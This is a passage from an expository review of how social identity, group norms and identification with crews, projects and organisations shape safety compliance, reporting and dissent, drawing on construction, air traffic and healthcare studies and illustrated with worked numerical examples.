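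*The psychological mechanism of construction workers' safety participation* distinguishes two things people can adopt from a group they identify with: its norms, meaning what members normally do, and its goals, such as finishing the project without injuries. Norms may be enough for compliance, since a worker can follow a rule just because other members do. Citizenship probably depends more on goals, because no group has a custom for every hazard. A worker who finds a gas bottle in an odd place may never have seen anyone deal with that, but if she shares the project's goals, she will still tell somebody.

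*Modeling the Effect of Group Norms on Construction Workers' Safety Behavior* provides some evidence on how group norms lead to action. It uses the theory of planned behaviour, in which people act on intentions that depend on their attitudes, what they think others expect and how much control they feel they have. Group norms affected behaviour through workers' attitudes, their intentions and their personal norms, meaning their own sense of what they ought to do. One would expect this if workers make the group's norm their own, because someone who wore a harness only to avoid teasing could follow the norm without changing her mind about harnesses. But people also tend to overestimate how many others share their views. A worker who dislikes harnesses may report that the whole crew dislikes them, in which case his attitude has produced the apparent norm.

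### Strength of identification and content of the norm

How strongly someone identifies with a group is a separate matter from what the group's norm asks of her. A simple model shows how the two combine. Each person has some chance of reporting a leak if left to her own inclination, and the norm pushes that chance up or down in proportion to how strongly she identifies:

chance of reporting = own inclination + identification × push of the norm

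In an invented example, everyone's own inclination is 50%. Identification is 0.8 for a strong identifier and 0.2 for a weak one, and the norm pushes up or down by 40 percentage points.

| | Norm favours reporting | Norm discourages reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Strong identification | 82% | 18% |
| Weak identification | 58% | 42% |

Someone who identifies strongly with a team that favours reporting needs little supervision. If she finds a leak at three in the morning, she phones it in because members of her team do that. An agency worker on a two-week contract may work beside the same team and hardly pick up its habit of reporting, so his employer has to rely more on supervision.

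A crew is most dangerous when it is close and prides itself on never stopping a job. A visitor may think it is the best crew on the site, because morale is high, turnover is low and hardly any problems are reported. A member who doesn't much care what the crew thinks is more than twice as likely to report a leak as its most loyal members. If a manager noticed that this member was isolated and sent everyone on a team-building weekend, the site could become less safe, because the member might start to care more about the crew's opinion and become less likely to report problems.

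The same numbers show why a correlation between identification and safety is hard to interpret. If half of a company's teams favour reporting and half discourage it, strong and weak identifiers both report 50% of leaks on average. A survey of the whole company would find no correlation, even though identification strongly affects reporting in every team. If three-quarters of the teams favour reporting, strong identifiers report 66% and weak ones 54%. A positive correlation may therefore mean only that most groups in the sample had norms that favour safety. The same survey in an industry with worse norms could find a negative correlation.

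A crew's norms may be strict about electrical isolation but lax about hard hats. Even people who identify strongly with a group sometimes break one of its norms because they think it harms the group.

*How and when organization identification promotes safety voice among healthcare professionals* (Hu and Casey, 2021) came close to testing the combination of how strongly people identify with a group and what the group values. Hu and Casey surveyed 165 staff of an Australian disability-care organisation, most of whom had no supervisory duties. Employees who identified with the organisation felt that safety was personally important only if they thought management cared about it. Those who felt that safety was personally important reported speaking up about it more.

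Management's perceived commitment to safety is a reasonable stand-in for the organisation's norm, so this finding supports the left-hand side of the table. It doesn't support the right-hand side, because where management seemed not to care, identification made no difference rather than making matters worse. Indifference from management is not the same as a norm against speaking up, so the push in the formula is close to zero and multiplying it by identification has little effect.

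More surprisingly, motivation made a difference to voice only where psychological safety was low, meaning that staff did not feel they could speak up without ridicule or punishment. Perhaps even people who care only moderately will speak up where it feels safe, so extra motivation adds little. But 165 people from a single employer are a small sample for a finding that depends on two such conditions at once, and the finding may not hold elsewhere.

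The 261 workers in the construction study of participation had jobs on temporary projects, so the researchers measured identification with the project rather than with a permanent employer. The measures of safety participation and rule compliance overlap, but workers who identified more with their project reported more participation even after the researchers controlled for compliance.

Suppose identification correlates at 0.4 with participation and 0.3 with compliance, and compliance and participation correlate at 0.6. Controlling for compliance would then reduce the correlation between identification and participation from 0.4 to about 0.29. It also removes some of the error from self-flattery, because someone who exaggerates how helpful he is will probably exaggerate how obedient he is too. The remaining correlation is more likely to concern voluntary effort. The norm probably favoured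 safety in this case, since project safety rules tend to be stricter than the habits of work groups.

Identification can also weaken for reasons outside the workplace. Safety Solutions' *Could a 'perceived stigma' of construction work cost lives?* (2025) reports a survey of 243 construction workers in China by Zhaobiao Zong and colleagues. Workers who thought society looks down on construction as dirty or low in status felt that their occupational identity was under threat, and were less motivated to work safely. Tajfel and Turner's theory would predict this, because people who get little self-esteem from a group have a reason to distance themselves from it and its standards. But shared low status can also draw a crew closer, and the effect on safety then depends on the crew's norms.

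### The two-stage model

Haslam and colleagues based their Two-Stage Social Identity Model of High-Reliability Organisations on the distinction between strength and content. In the identity development stage, members come to share a sense of "us". In the identity realisation stage, they come to see reliable behaviour as part of what "us" means, and act accordingly.

A shared identity mainly adds trust. People are more willing to give sensitive information to someone who seems to speak for "us", partly because they expect that person not to use it against them. A technician who has left a valve half open will admit it sooner to an operator she sees as a colleague than to one she sees as a representative of management. Haslam and colleagues connect this with what Weick and Roberts called collective mind, in which people fit their own tasks to everybody else's and act as if they were a group.

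Trust alone doesn't make an organisation reliable, because people who trust each other can agree to skip a check. Haslam and colleagues therefore use the second stage to add the five hallmarks of high-reliability organisations. Preoccupation with failure, for example, has to become something members practise because of who they are, rather than a line in the manual.

To bring about that change, an organisation has to compare what members actually do (the descriptive norm) with what they believe they ought to do (the injunctive norm). Counting errors and incidents gives only part of the descriptive norm, so the organisation also has to find out whether teams discuss errors openly, whether people think reporting will harm their careers, and whether they regard the safety rules as important or as a nuisance. If 95% of a team agreed that members ought to report near misses but only 20% had reported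 the last one they saw, telling the team that reporting matters would achieve little because its members already believe it. Complaining on a poster that hardly anyone reports could even make things worse, because newcomers would learn that a typical member keeps quiet.

One complaint about earlier research is that it describes reliable behaviour without explaining how people come to adopt it. In these terms, the complaint is that researchers have studied identity realisation and neglected identity development. This is a fair criticism of the five hallmarks, because a company could publish them without changing what anyone does. It is less fair to Weick and Roberts, whose 1993 article already addressed how people come to act as a group. Haslam and colleagues take much of their account of the first stage from them.

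They also acknowledge that knowing the two stages doesn't tell an organisation how to get through them. For that they propose identity leadership, in which leaders build a shared sense of "us" and make safety part of that identity.

The order of the stages matters more than Haslam and colleagues allow. In the table above, the figure for a crew that discourages reporting falls from 42% to 18% as its members identify more strongly. An organisation that built identification before addressing norms would therefore make its worst crews worse in the meantime. Haslam and colleagues do call the two processes interrelated, and it seems safest to work on both together or to start with the norms.

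The model is an argument from existing research, and the evidence for its two parts is uneven. Haslam and colleagues cite experiments in which cohesive groups made better decisions when their norm was to think critically than when it was to agree, which supports the claim that content matters. But making a group decision is quite different from reporting a colleague's mistake, and surveys such as Hu and Casey's have so far tested only part of the pattern in workplaces where safety is at stake.

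### Learning from consequences

A different account of how people adopt a safety culture puts more weight on what happens after they act. In 2010 Timothy Vogus, Kathleen Sutcliffe and Karl Weick, writing about hospitals, distinguished between enabling a safety culture, which leaders do by drawing attention to safety, and enacting it, which staff do in their daily practice. Psychologists have since extended this into a general framework that also draws on social identity theory. It has seven enabling conditions:

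- leaders who put safety first
- safety policies and resources
- a cohesive work group
- psychological safety
- knowledge of hazards and procedures
- a sense of control over one's work
- personal commitment to safety

Under these conditions, employees come to share values and assumptions about safety, which they express in four kinds of behaviour: communication, teamwork, incident reporting, and fair reward and punishment. The results of this behaviour then affect the culture. If the technician reports a worn seal and a fitter replaces it that afternoon, she learns that reporting works, but if nothing happens for a month, she learns that it doesn't and may not bother next time. When many employees have similar experiences over a long period, their shared assumptions change.

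Both accounts use identification to explain why employees adopt their group's values. The two-stage model starts from identification, whereas the general framework treats a cohesive group as one of seven conditions. The framework therefore better explains why a loyal team might stop reporting, for instance because the maintenance budget is too small for anyone to act on reports. It is weaker at distinguishing how strongly members identify with a group from what the group values. It treats cohesion as helping safety culture, but a cohesive crew can just as easily preserve a bad habit.

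Learning from consequences also has a weakness in dangerous work, because shortcuts usually succeed. Suppose that skipping a pressure check causes an accident once in 5,000 times, and that a crew skips it on each of 250 working days a year. The crew has a 95% chance of getting through the first year without an accident, and would wait twenty years for one on average, while saving a few minutes every working day. Its members conclude from experience that the check is unnecessary, and new members learn this from colleagues who sincerely believe it. Near-miss reports can partly correct the error by letting people learn from harmless events, but only if the crew already values reporting.

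### Air traffic workers and their colleagues' loyalty

Morgan Tear's 2023 study, *Understanding safety culture and safety citizenship through the lens of social identity*, tested some of these ideas on survey data from 1,427 air traffic workers. Tear measured workers' own organisational identification and their meta-identity, which is how strongly they think others in the organisation identify with it. A simple questionnaire might measure the first with "I feel that I belong here" and the second with "People here feel that they belong".

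People can identify strongly with their organisation without believing that their colleagues do. For example, ten controllers may each feel strongly attached to their organisation but believe that the other nine are only there for the salary. They would then have high organisational identification and low meta-identity. Tear treats meta-identity as a way of framing culture in terms of social identity. This makes sense because a culture consists of what people share, and they can act on what they share only if they notice it.

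Both measures mediated the link between safety culture and safety citizenship, but meta-identity was a stronger mediator among workers who themselves identified more with the organisation.

Self-categorisation theory offers a plausible explanation for this last result. A controller who feels part of the organisation takes her colleagues' commitment as evidence of what "we" are like, and so of what she should be like. A controller who thinks of the organisation only as the place where she works can see the same commitment without feeling that it applies to her. If this is right, campaigns that appeal to group norms may have more influence on people who see strong commitment around them, as Tear suggests.

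Tear's holdout test, which checks a result on answers set aside from the original analysis, is particularly useful for testing whether the strength of a relationship depends on a third measure, because researchers can try so many combinations of measures from one questionnaire. Someone who tested 20 unrelated combinations at the usual 5% level would have a 64% chance of finding at least one apparent effect. A false effect would have only a 5% chance of passing the same test on the answers set aside. But the holdout test does not protect against misleading questions, because both parts of the sample answered the same ones.

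Some of the link between safety culture and meta-identity may come from the similarity of the questions, since both sets usually ask what managers and colleagues are like. A worker who is temporarily fed up with her colleagues may rate both lower, but her answers about her own sense of belonging would probably change less.

### How one mediator can depend on another measure

Statisticians call this pattern moderated mediation. The perceived culture goes with more citizenship through meta-identity (mediation), and the strength of that indirect path depends on something else, here the worker's own identification (moderation). One way to write it is:

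indirect effect = a(b1 + b3W)

Here a is the effect of perceived culture on meta-identity. W is the worker's own identification, measured in standard deviations above or below the average. The effect of meta-identity on citizenship is b1 for a worker of average identification, and it grows by b3 for every standard deviation above that. With the invented values a = 0.5, b1 = 0.2 and b3 = 0.1, the results are:

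| Worker's own identification (W) | Effect of meta-identity on citizenship (b1 + b3W) | Indirect effect of culture |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (below average) | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 0 (average) | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| 1 (above average) | 0.3 | 0.15 |

In this example, the same improvement in culture has three times as much effect through meta-identity on a worker in the bottom row as on one in the top row. At W = −2 the effect is zero, so colleagues' loyalty would make no difference to a worker who felt very detached. These values illustrate one form the pattern could take and are not Tear's estimate.

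The same indirect effects could also arise if a worker's own identification affects how she sees her colleagues rather than how she responds to them. The effect of culture on meta-identity might then be 0.5 + 0.25W, and the effect of meta-identity on citizenship 0.2 for everyone, which again gives indirect effects of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15. In this case, a detached worker doesn't connect a good culture with committed colleagues, whereas in the earlier case she sees their commitment and ignores it. An organisation could help her in this case by showing her how committed they are, but this would do much less in the earlier one.

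### Could something else explain the correlations?

A single survey can't show that identity came first, since a controller who speaks up successfully may then feel more part of the organisation. Managers tend to rate the culture more highly, and they may also feel more attached to the organisation and find it easier to speak up. Unless an analysis controls for rank, some of the apparent effect of identity may be due to seniority.

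Social exchange is the most serious rival explanation, since workers may put extra effort into safety to repay good treatment rather than because they identify with a group. Suppose that good treatment correlates 0.7 with ratings of the culture, 0.6 with identification and 0.5 with citizenship, and that these three are otherwise unrelated. Culture will then correlate 0.42 with identification and 0.35 with citizenship, and identification will correlate 0.30 with citizenship. A standard mediation analysis that left out good treatment would give an indirect effect of about 0.08 through identification, although identification has no effect at all. In a sample of 1,427, this would be far too large to attribute to chance, and it would appear again in a holdout test.

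The offshore survey by Reader and colleagues has the opposite limitation, because workers who feel supported may also come to identify with the company. Curcuruto and Griffin measured affective commitment, which is similar enough to identification that their results also fit either explanation.

Hofmann and colleagues argued that employees repay a good supervisor in whatever way their group values. If so, a sense of debt would produce more safety citizenship where the safety climate is good and little where it is poor, which is much the same pattern that Hu and Casey found for identification. An interaction between how strongly employees identify with a group and what the group values therefore doesn't settle whether identification or a sense of debt explains their behaviour.

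Meta-identity is harder to explain by social exchange. A worker's obligation to the company depends on how it has treated her, and there is no obvious reason why her colleagues' loyalty should increase it. She might take their loyalty as a sign that the company treats people well, but it isn't clear why that should matter more to workers who identify strongly themselves. Tear's result on this point therefore favours the identity explanation, though not decisively.

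*Meta-identification* (Steffens, Greenaway and colleagues, 2024) reports two surveys and three experiments from outside safety research, with 3,992 participants in all. People who thought the other members of a group identified strongly with it found the group more meaningful and had more confidence in what it could do. This perception also promoted organisational citizenship and, in some settings, improved performance. Its effects went beyond those of people's own identification with the group. The experiments make it more plausible that perceiving others' identification comes before extra effort, but they don't show whether people would take a social risk such as challenging a supervisor.

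A clearer test of whether identity or exchange explains safety behaviour would change how salient a group membership is without changing how people are treated. Researchers could ask a random selection of controllers to write about their team for a few minutes and the rest to write about a hobby. All of them would then decide which of a series of fictional incidents to report. A short writing task can't change what controllers owe their employer, although it might remind some of them of the debt. If writing about the team led to more reports in teams that favour reporting and fewer in teams that discourage it, a sense of debt would be a poor explanation for both results.

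## Whose safety rules do people follow when the crew and the company differ?

When a crew's habits conflict with the site's safety rules, both seem to affect what workers do. The site's rules have more influence, relative to the crew's habits, on workers who identify with the project as a whole. Most of the evidence comes from construction, where a worker's crew, his employer and the company that runs the site are often three separate groups.

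### Concrete crews and site managers

In 2015 Danish researchers published interviews with 13 concrete crews, totalling 53 people, at five large construction sites. They interviewed the crews in groups and asked workers shorter questions on the job. They concluded that the way work is organised leads crew members to identify with one another and distances them from the site's managers, whom they come to see as a separate group.

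The researchers found that crews on Danish construction sites could resist site safety rules. A crew usually works at the same time as other crews but independently of them. Its members eat lunch together in their cars or huts, take their breaks together, and have little to do with management during the day. A concrete worker may spend his whole week with the same three or four people and meet the site manager only when something has gone wrong. In the terms of self-categorisation theory, a division into "us" and "the site office" fits nearly everything he sees, so a new rule from the office is the other group's rule. Clipping on a harness because the manager told him to means giving way to an outsider, whereas he acts as a member of the crew if he does it because his crewmates do.

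Pay could explain this resistance more simply. A crew on piece rates loses pay when it spends ten minutes fetching the right ladder, so its members might resist the rule even if they thought of the manager as one of them. If identity matters, crews should resist even rules that don't reduce their pay, such as a change in the colour of their vests, and should accept some precautions that do when a respected crewmate proposes them. Interviews with 13 crews can reveal the reasons people give, but they can't separate the effects of pay and identity or show how common resistance is.

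Resisting the company's safety rules doesn't always make a crew less safe. A concrete crew may have its own precautions, which its members trust because they worked them out themselves. A rule written for every trade on the site may also suit some of them badly.

### A survey at two hospital sites

Four of the same researchers followed the interviews with a questionnaire. *Social identity, safety climate and self-reported accidents among construction workers* (2017) covers 478 workers building two large public hospitals in Denmark. They came from 15 workgroups, each from a different company, and included carpenters, painters, electricians, bricklayers and concrete workers. The workers couldn't fill in forms during working time because of piece rates and tight schedules, so a researcher joined their unpaid lunch breaks, brought sandwiches and collected the forms at the end. Nobody who came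 to lunch refused, and only about 5% of the workers didn't come.

The statements about identity came in pairs, such as "I share the goals and values of my workgroup" and "I share the goals and values of the construction site." In every company, workers identified more with the workgroup than with the site. They had belonged to their workgroup for 2.3 years on average, and most would leave the site once their part of the job was done.

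Identification correlated with a better safety climate at both levels, at 0.56 for the workgroup and 0.53 for the site. The researchers had predicted a stronger link for the workgroup and counted this as support, but chance could easily produce a gap of 0.03 in a sample of 478. The wording of the questionnaire may also have contributed to the gap. The researchers dropped the negatively worded statements about the workgroup because the answers fitted poorly with the rest. With fewer such statements left, people who tend to agree with whatever they read will score high on both identification and workgroup climate.

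They also found a positive correlation of 0.37 between identification with the workgroup and the site's safety climate, which fits awkwardly with the interviews. If loyalty to the crew turned managers into outsiders, the most loyal crew members should think worst of how the site treats safety. The correlation arises partly because people who identify with their workgroup also tend to identify with the site (the correlation is 0.52). Among workers who identify equally with the site, the 0.37 shrinks to about 0.13, so loyalty to the crew by itself went with only a slightly better view of how the site treats safety. Both findings could be right, since the hospital sites may have had better managers than the sites in the interviews, but a close crew evidently doesn't have to set itself against the site.

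The survey also asked whether workers had experienced any of eight types of accident in the last 14 days, counting events such as slips and falls even if they caused no injury. The researchers reported the link with safety climate as an odds ratio. The odds of an accident are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 20% risk means odds of 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25. An odds ratio of 0.59 means that the odds are multiplied by 0.59 for each additional unit of climate score. One additional unit would therefore lower odds of 0.25 to about 0.148, which is a risk of 0.148 ÷ 1.148, or 13%.

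| | Odds ratio | p-value | Approximate 95% range | Risk after one unit, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workgroup climate | 0.59 | 0.028 | 0.37 to 0.94 | 12.9% |
| Site climate | 0.68 | 0.072 | 0.45 to 1.03 | 14.5% |

The researchers concluded that a good climate in the workgroup reduces the risk of accidents more than a good climate on the site, but their figures don't establish this. The workgroup result passes the usual 5% threshold and the site result narrowly misses it, which isn't evidence that the two effects differ. The ranges around the two estimates, calculated from the p-values, overlap almost completely. If the estimates were independent, a gap at least this large would appear about two times in three even if both climates reduced risk equally. The estimates come from the same workers, which changes that figure but not the conclusion.

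The two climates also had a correlation of 0.77. Workers who thought well of safety in their workgroup mostly thought well of it on the site too, so the data contain few clear cases of a careful crew on a careless site or the reverse, which are the cases that would show whose rules people follow. The workgroup climate measure included statements about the workgroup's boss, so it partly measures the lowest level of management and not just the influence of colleagues.

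The accident question covers only two weeks, which is short enough for people to remember, and it picks up minor events that would never reach an official record. But the accidents came before the questionnaire and may have lowered the climate scores, and some workers may have chosen not to mention a fall. The survey also did not directly measure whether anyone followed a safety rule.

### How project identification changes the balance

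In 2016, Choi, Ahn and Lee distinguished the workgroup norm, which is what workers think their crewmates find acceptable, from the management norm, which is what they think managers find acceptable. They also measured how strongly workers identified with the project. According to Choi and Lee's summary in *Impact of the Strictness and Cohesiveness of Management Feedback*, both norms influenced safety behaviour, but project identification strengthened the influence of the management norm and weakened that of the workgroup norm. So if a crew thinks little of hard hats, a member who identifies with the project may be less influenced by that opinion than one who doesn't.

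In a related 2017 study, the same three researchers found that project identity was the weakest of several identities that construction workers held. If so, the identity that would do most to help workers accept the site's rules is also their weakest.

Workers don't seem to need much time to identify with a project. More than half of the 261 workers in *The psychological mechanism of construction workers' safety participation* had been on their current project for less than three months, yet time on the project had almost no correlation with how strongly they identified with it. Workers who identified more with the project also reported following safety rules more (a correlation of 0.53). This link was weaker (a standardised coefficient of 0.30) once the analysis accounted for how workers saw their managers' leadership and communication.

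Identifying with the project makes a worker more careful only if the project's rules are stricter than his crew's norms, as they often are on paper. But if managers quietly accept shortcuts to meet the handover date, identifying with the project should make him less careful than identifying with his crew would.

Management may also matter more for some kinds of work than for others. In *Differences in Workers' Safety Behavior by Project Size and Risk Level*, a study of South Korean construction, management commitment had the greatest impact on safety behaviour in large projects and in low-risk work, while workers' own perception of safety had the greatest impact in small projects and in high-risk work. The risk result makes sense, since a worker at the edge of a roof can see the danger, while someone drilling a few holes feels safe without goggles and may wear them only if management insists.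 The size result fits poorly with the claim that the crew matters more than the site, because the two Danish hospitals were large projects. However, a worker's own perception of safety is not the same as his crew's norm, so the Korean study doesn't directly compare crew and company either.

### What the simulations can add

Researchers have also studied these influences with agent-based simulations. In these, a computer program creates many artificial workers, gives each of them simple rules, and lets them interact. Choi and Lee built one with 200 workers in 20 crews and ran it for 150 simulated days. When a simulated worker meets a hazard, he compares how dangerous it seems with how much risk he accepts, and goes ahead if the danger seems smaller. Leaving out random error, the risk he accepts is:

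accepted risk = (1 − w) × own attitude + w × [(1 − p) × workgroup norm + p × management norm]

Here w is the weight of social influence and p is the worker's project identification. Each norm is the level of risk he thinks the group accepts. All values lie between 0 and 1. In an invented example, w is 0.75, the worker's own attitude is 0.5, and he thinks his crew accepts a risk of 0.8 and managers accept 0.3. He then accepts a risk of 0.65 if his project identification is weak (p = 0.2) and about 0.43 if it is strong (p = 0.8). If he rates a hazard's risk at 0.5, he goes ahead in the first case and stops in the second.

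The simulated workers infer the management norm from what happens after an unsafe act, not from written rules. If a manager objects, they conclude that the risk was too high, and if nobody objects, they conclude that management accepts it. This is probably the most realistic part of the model. A site may have a written rule requiring harnesses, but if a manager regularly walks past men without them, workers learn that management treats harnesses as optional.

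In *An Empirically Based Agent-Based Model of the Sociocognitive Process*, Choi and Lee used this approach to compare interventions. They concluded that promoting project identification would be effective on moderate-risk sites. On low-risk sites, it and other interventions would achieve little without very strict feedback from management. A likely reason is that crews and ordinary managers both accept small hazards, so it makes no difference which of them the worker listens to. This agrees with the Korean finding about low-risk work.

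Ye, Yue and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Sociocognitive Process of Construction Workers' Unsafe Behaviors*, simulated the influence of managers, foremen and coworkers. They compared safety communication, training, feedback on behaviour, the example that others set, and social identity. Of these, social identity reduced unsafe behaviour the most.

Neither simulation result is independent evidence that identity matters among real workers, because a simulation can only return what its assumptions imply. In Choi and Lee's equation, raising p moves weight from the crew's norm to the managers' norm, so more identification makes workers more cautious if managers accept less risk than the crew. If the two norms in the example are swapped, so that managers accept 0.8 and the crew 0.3, the same increase in identification raises the accepted risk from about 0.43 to 0.65. Ye and colleagues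 assumed that workers who identify with managers and foremen respond more to their feedback and example. Identity therefore strengthens two of the other four factors, which may be why it ranked first.

Simulations are more useful for finding consequences that nobody deliberately built in. *Impact of the Dynamicity of Workgroup Changes on Social Influence*, by Choi and Lee, simulates workgroups that come and go. On high-risk sites, the incident rate was 18% lower when workgroups left within a few weeks than when everybody stayed for the whole project. Choi and Lee think newcomers pick up lenient norms from established workers, and people who leave quickly have less time to learn them. But the simulated workers also become bolder each time an unsafe act has no bad result, and those who stay longest have the most time to become bold. The lower rate may therefore have little to do with norms.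 It would also be a poor reason to break up experienced crews, because the simulated workers have no skills that improve with practice.

### Rank and national culture

The people who write safety rules usually outrank the people who have to follow them. In *Safety culture and power*, Tear and Reader (2018) studied how rank affects views of safety culture, using answers from 13,573 controllers, engineers, administrative staff and managers at 21 national air traffic providers. As in the earlier European survey by Reader and colleagues, managers rated the safety culture higher than front-line staff did, and ratings were lower in countries where people accept unequal power more readily (a large "power distance"). The new finding was that the gap between managers and both controllers and administrative staff was wider in those countries.

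This is probably because many acts that keep an organisation safe involve some risk to the person who does them. Admitting a mistake or telling a superior that a procedure doesn't work is harder where superiors expect deference. A controller who thinks a procedure is unworkable may quietly work around it, while his manager hears no objection and assumes that everyone follows it. Both could answer a questionnaire honestly and describe the same workplace very differently. If this is right, managers' impressions of whether staff accept the rules are least reliable where the hierarchy is steepest.

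Social identity might add to this effect, since a steep hierarchy gives people more reason to see managers and staff as separate groups. But fear of the boss would be enough to explain the finding.

Part of the wider gap may come from differences in how front-line staff use the rating scale, a problem the earlier survey had too. People with a low opinion of the safety culture may also still follow the rules. Staff in a strict hierarchy, for example, might follow procedures very closely and still think that management cares little about safety.

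Rank doesn't always divide people into separate groups. Löwstedt and Räisänen (2014), in *Social identity in construction*, studied a large construction company where the vast majority of managers, whatever their role, defined themselves by "being a construction worker", which they associated with being practical and having many years in the industry. Crews may listen more to a manager like that than to someone who has only worked in an office. But the same identity made the managers unlikely to embrace a new strategy the company presented at a workshop. They seem to have treated the strategy much as the Danish concrete crews treated site rules, as something from people who don't do the real work.

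### Belonging to the crew and the site

The researchers who interviewed the Danish crews suggested dual identity as a remedy, which means identifying with both a subgroup, such as a crew, and the wider organisation. The idea is attractive because nobody has to care less about the crew. A concrete worker who is proud of both his crew and the hospital it is building might see the site's rules as partly his own.

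Some of the evidence is encouraging. In the hospital survey, workers who identified more with their workgroup also tended to identify more with the site, so loyalty to one doesn't seem to reduce loyalty to the other. Choi, Ahn and Lee's results suggest that identifying with the project makes a worker less dependent on his crew's norms. The 261-worker survey suggests that workers can develop some loyalty even to a project that lasts only a few months. In that survey, project identification had a correlation of 0.79 with the belief that managers were open and listened to workers, so managers might strengthen identification by doing both. A correlation that high may also mean that both sets of questions partly measure a single general opinion of the site. *Harnessing Project Identity and Safety Norms to Promote Construction Workers' Safety Behavior* (Bae, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports a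 later field intervention based on project identification.

However, none of this evidence tests the effect of dual identity itself. To do that, researchers would have to compare workers who identify with both the crew and the project with workers who identify only with the project. If the two groups followed the rules equally well, identifying with the crew would add nothing. Choi and Lee's equation can't answer this question because it gives the crew's norm only the weight left over from the management norm. A simulated worker can therefore never give full weight to both, as a person with a strong dual identity is supposed to.

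It is also unclear which wider organisation a construction worker should identify with. A carpenter on one of the hospital sites had a crew, an employer, a main contractor and a client. Research on Australian sites found that subcontracted workers distinguished their own company's approach to safety from the main contractor's. If the carpenter's employer rewards speed and the main contractor insists on proper scaffolding, identifying more with "the organisation" could make him more or less careful, depending on which of the two he identifies with.

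Even someone with a strong dual identity has to choose when the two groups want different things. Suppose a crew is ready to pour concrete, but the site's rules require it to wait an hour for an inspection. According to Turner's theory, the situation affects which identity is salient. With his crewmates beside him and the site manager in an office, a worker will probably think of himself as a crew member. Dual identity seems more likely to help if somebody present belongs to both groups.

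Foremen are well placed to influence whose safety rules a crew follows. In the 261-worker survey, they identified slightly more with the project than other workers did (a correlation of 0.15). Ye and colleagues note that foremen in China often do construction work themselves and may be relatives, friends or fellow townspeople of the workers they supervise. In their simulation, foremen did more than managers or coworkers to reduce unsafe behaviour, although this partly reflects the decision to model them as both supervisors and role models. A foreman who waits for the inspection before pouring makes waiting normal for the crew, while one who starts early gives them good reason to think that neither the crew nor the site takes the inspection seriously.

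## Does loyalty to the group make people report problems or keep quiet?

Loyalty to a group seems to make people more willing to raise a problem inside it and less willing to report it to outsiders. A concrete worker whose crew starts pouring before the inspection may tell the foreman that this is a mistake and still say nothing to the site manager. Some psychologists have argued that loyal members keep quiet, and others that they are the ones who object. These predictions conflict less than they seem to, because noticing a problem, telling a crewmate and telling a regulator are different acts.

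### Why loyal members might keep quiet

The best-known account of silence in close groups is groupthink, which the American psychologist Irving Janis described in 1972. He wanted to explain why President Kennedy's advisers had approved the disastrous Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. In Janis's account, members of a close group want unanimity so much that they stop appraising the alternatives realistically. An adviser with a doubt sees that nobody else seems worried and says nothing, and his silence reassures the next person. Members also come to believe that the plan is sounder than it is, so they have fewer doubts to suppress.

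Tests of Janis's groupthink theory have had mixed results. In 1979 Philip Tetlock compared public statements by leaders in cases that Janis had classed as groupthink with statements from cases of good decision-making. The groupthink leaders described the issues more simply and their own side more favourably, as Janis would expect, but they were no more hostile to their opponents. Haslam and colleagues cite two studies from 1998 that support the theory less. Randall Peterson and colleagues found signs of groupthink about as often behind good outcomes as behind bad ones. Roderick Kramer found that documents from the Kennedy administration don't support the sharp contrast Janis drew between the Bay of Pigs and the Cuban missile crisis, which Janis treated as a model of good deliberation.

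Part of the problem is that Janis and many of his followers started from decisions that had failed badly. Suppose that close groups and loose groups each make 100 decisions, and 20 in each set fail. A researcher who studies only the failures will find 20 cases of close groups that failed, even though closeness made no difference. Janis included only a few successes for comparison, and he chose them himself.

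Fear of looking bad is a simpler reason for silence. *Protecting the Ego* (2023) reports data from 339 construction workers on anticipated image risk, the belief that an action might make others think less of you. Workers who expected more damage to their image practised less safety citizenship, partly because they felt less responsible for safety and had a weaker sense of belonging. The effect was smaller among workers with a proactive personality.

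Here, workers who feared for their image tended to have a weaker sense of belonging, which fits poorly with the idea that loyalty causes silence. If people kept quiet because they cared so much about the crew's opinion, those with the strongest sense of belonging should have been the quietest. It is unclear which came first, the fear or the weaker belonging, since a worker who already feels like an outsider has good reason to expect a poor reception.

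Studies reviewed in *The Social Psychology of Whistleblowing* (Anvari, 2018) suggest that people also keep quiet to protect each other. Accounting staff in Barbados were less willing to report a wrongdoer who was a friend. Medical students in focus groups gave camaraderie as a main reason for not reporting fellow students. Surveys have also found less whistleblowing in smaller work groups, where people presumably know each other better.

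Loyalty can lead people to deceive as well as to keep quiet. In 2010 Elizabeth Umphress, John Bingham and Marie Mitchell studied what they called unethical pro-organisational behaviour, meaning unethical acts that an employee commits to benefit the employer, such as hiding damaging information from the public. In two surveys, employees who identified strongly with their organisation were more willing to do such things only if they also believed firmly in returning favours. A plant manager who conceals a leak from an inspector may therefore feel that he is repaying a company that has been good to him. Social exchange theory explains safety citizenship by the same sense of debt.

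### Why loyal members might object

Dominic Packer, a social psychologist, made the opposite prediction in *On Being Both With Us and Against Us* in 2008. His normative conflict model distinguishes between people who break a norm because they have stopped caring about the group and distance themselves from it, and people who break it because they care about the group and want to change the norm. The model predicts that strongly identified members will usually conform, but will challenge a norm that conflicts with another standard they hold, especially if they think the norm is harming the group.

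| | Sees little harm in the norm | Sees serious harm to the group |
|---|---|---|
| Strong identification | Conforms | Objects, or conforms uneasily if objecting seems hopeless |
| Weak identification | Conforms less closely | Withdraws or leaves |

Packer (2009) examined how speaking up about a problem that harms a group depends on the combination of how strongly people identify with the group, how worried they privately are about the problem, and whether they expect other members to agree with them. People who identified strongly and were worried voiced their concern whether or not they expected agreement. Those who identified weakly tended to stay silent. This is difficult to reconcile with groupthink, in which the members who care most about the group should be the most reluctant to disturb its unity.

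Packer and Chasteen (2010) reported four studies in *Loyal Deviance*. In the first, people who identified strongly with their groups recalled past disagreements and said they had spoken up for the group's sake. In two experiments, strong identifiers were willing to dissent after reflecting on how a norm could harm the group, but not after reflecting on how the same norm could harm individuals. The last study measured whether people actually expressed their opinions in what they believed was an online chat room, and found the same pattern.

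The experiments are good evidence that thinking about harm to the group makes loyal members more willing to object, because the researchers assigned what each participant thought about. They are weaker evidence about the effect of identification itself, because participants already differed in how strongly they identified with the group. Disagreeing in a chat room is also much easier than telling a foreman to stop a concrete pour while a loaded lorry waits.

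A rough way to reconcile Packer with Janis is to separate seeing a problem from speaking about it:

chance of objecting = chance of seeing the harm × chance of speaking once one sees it

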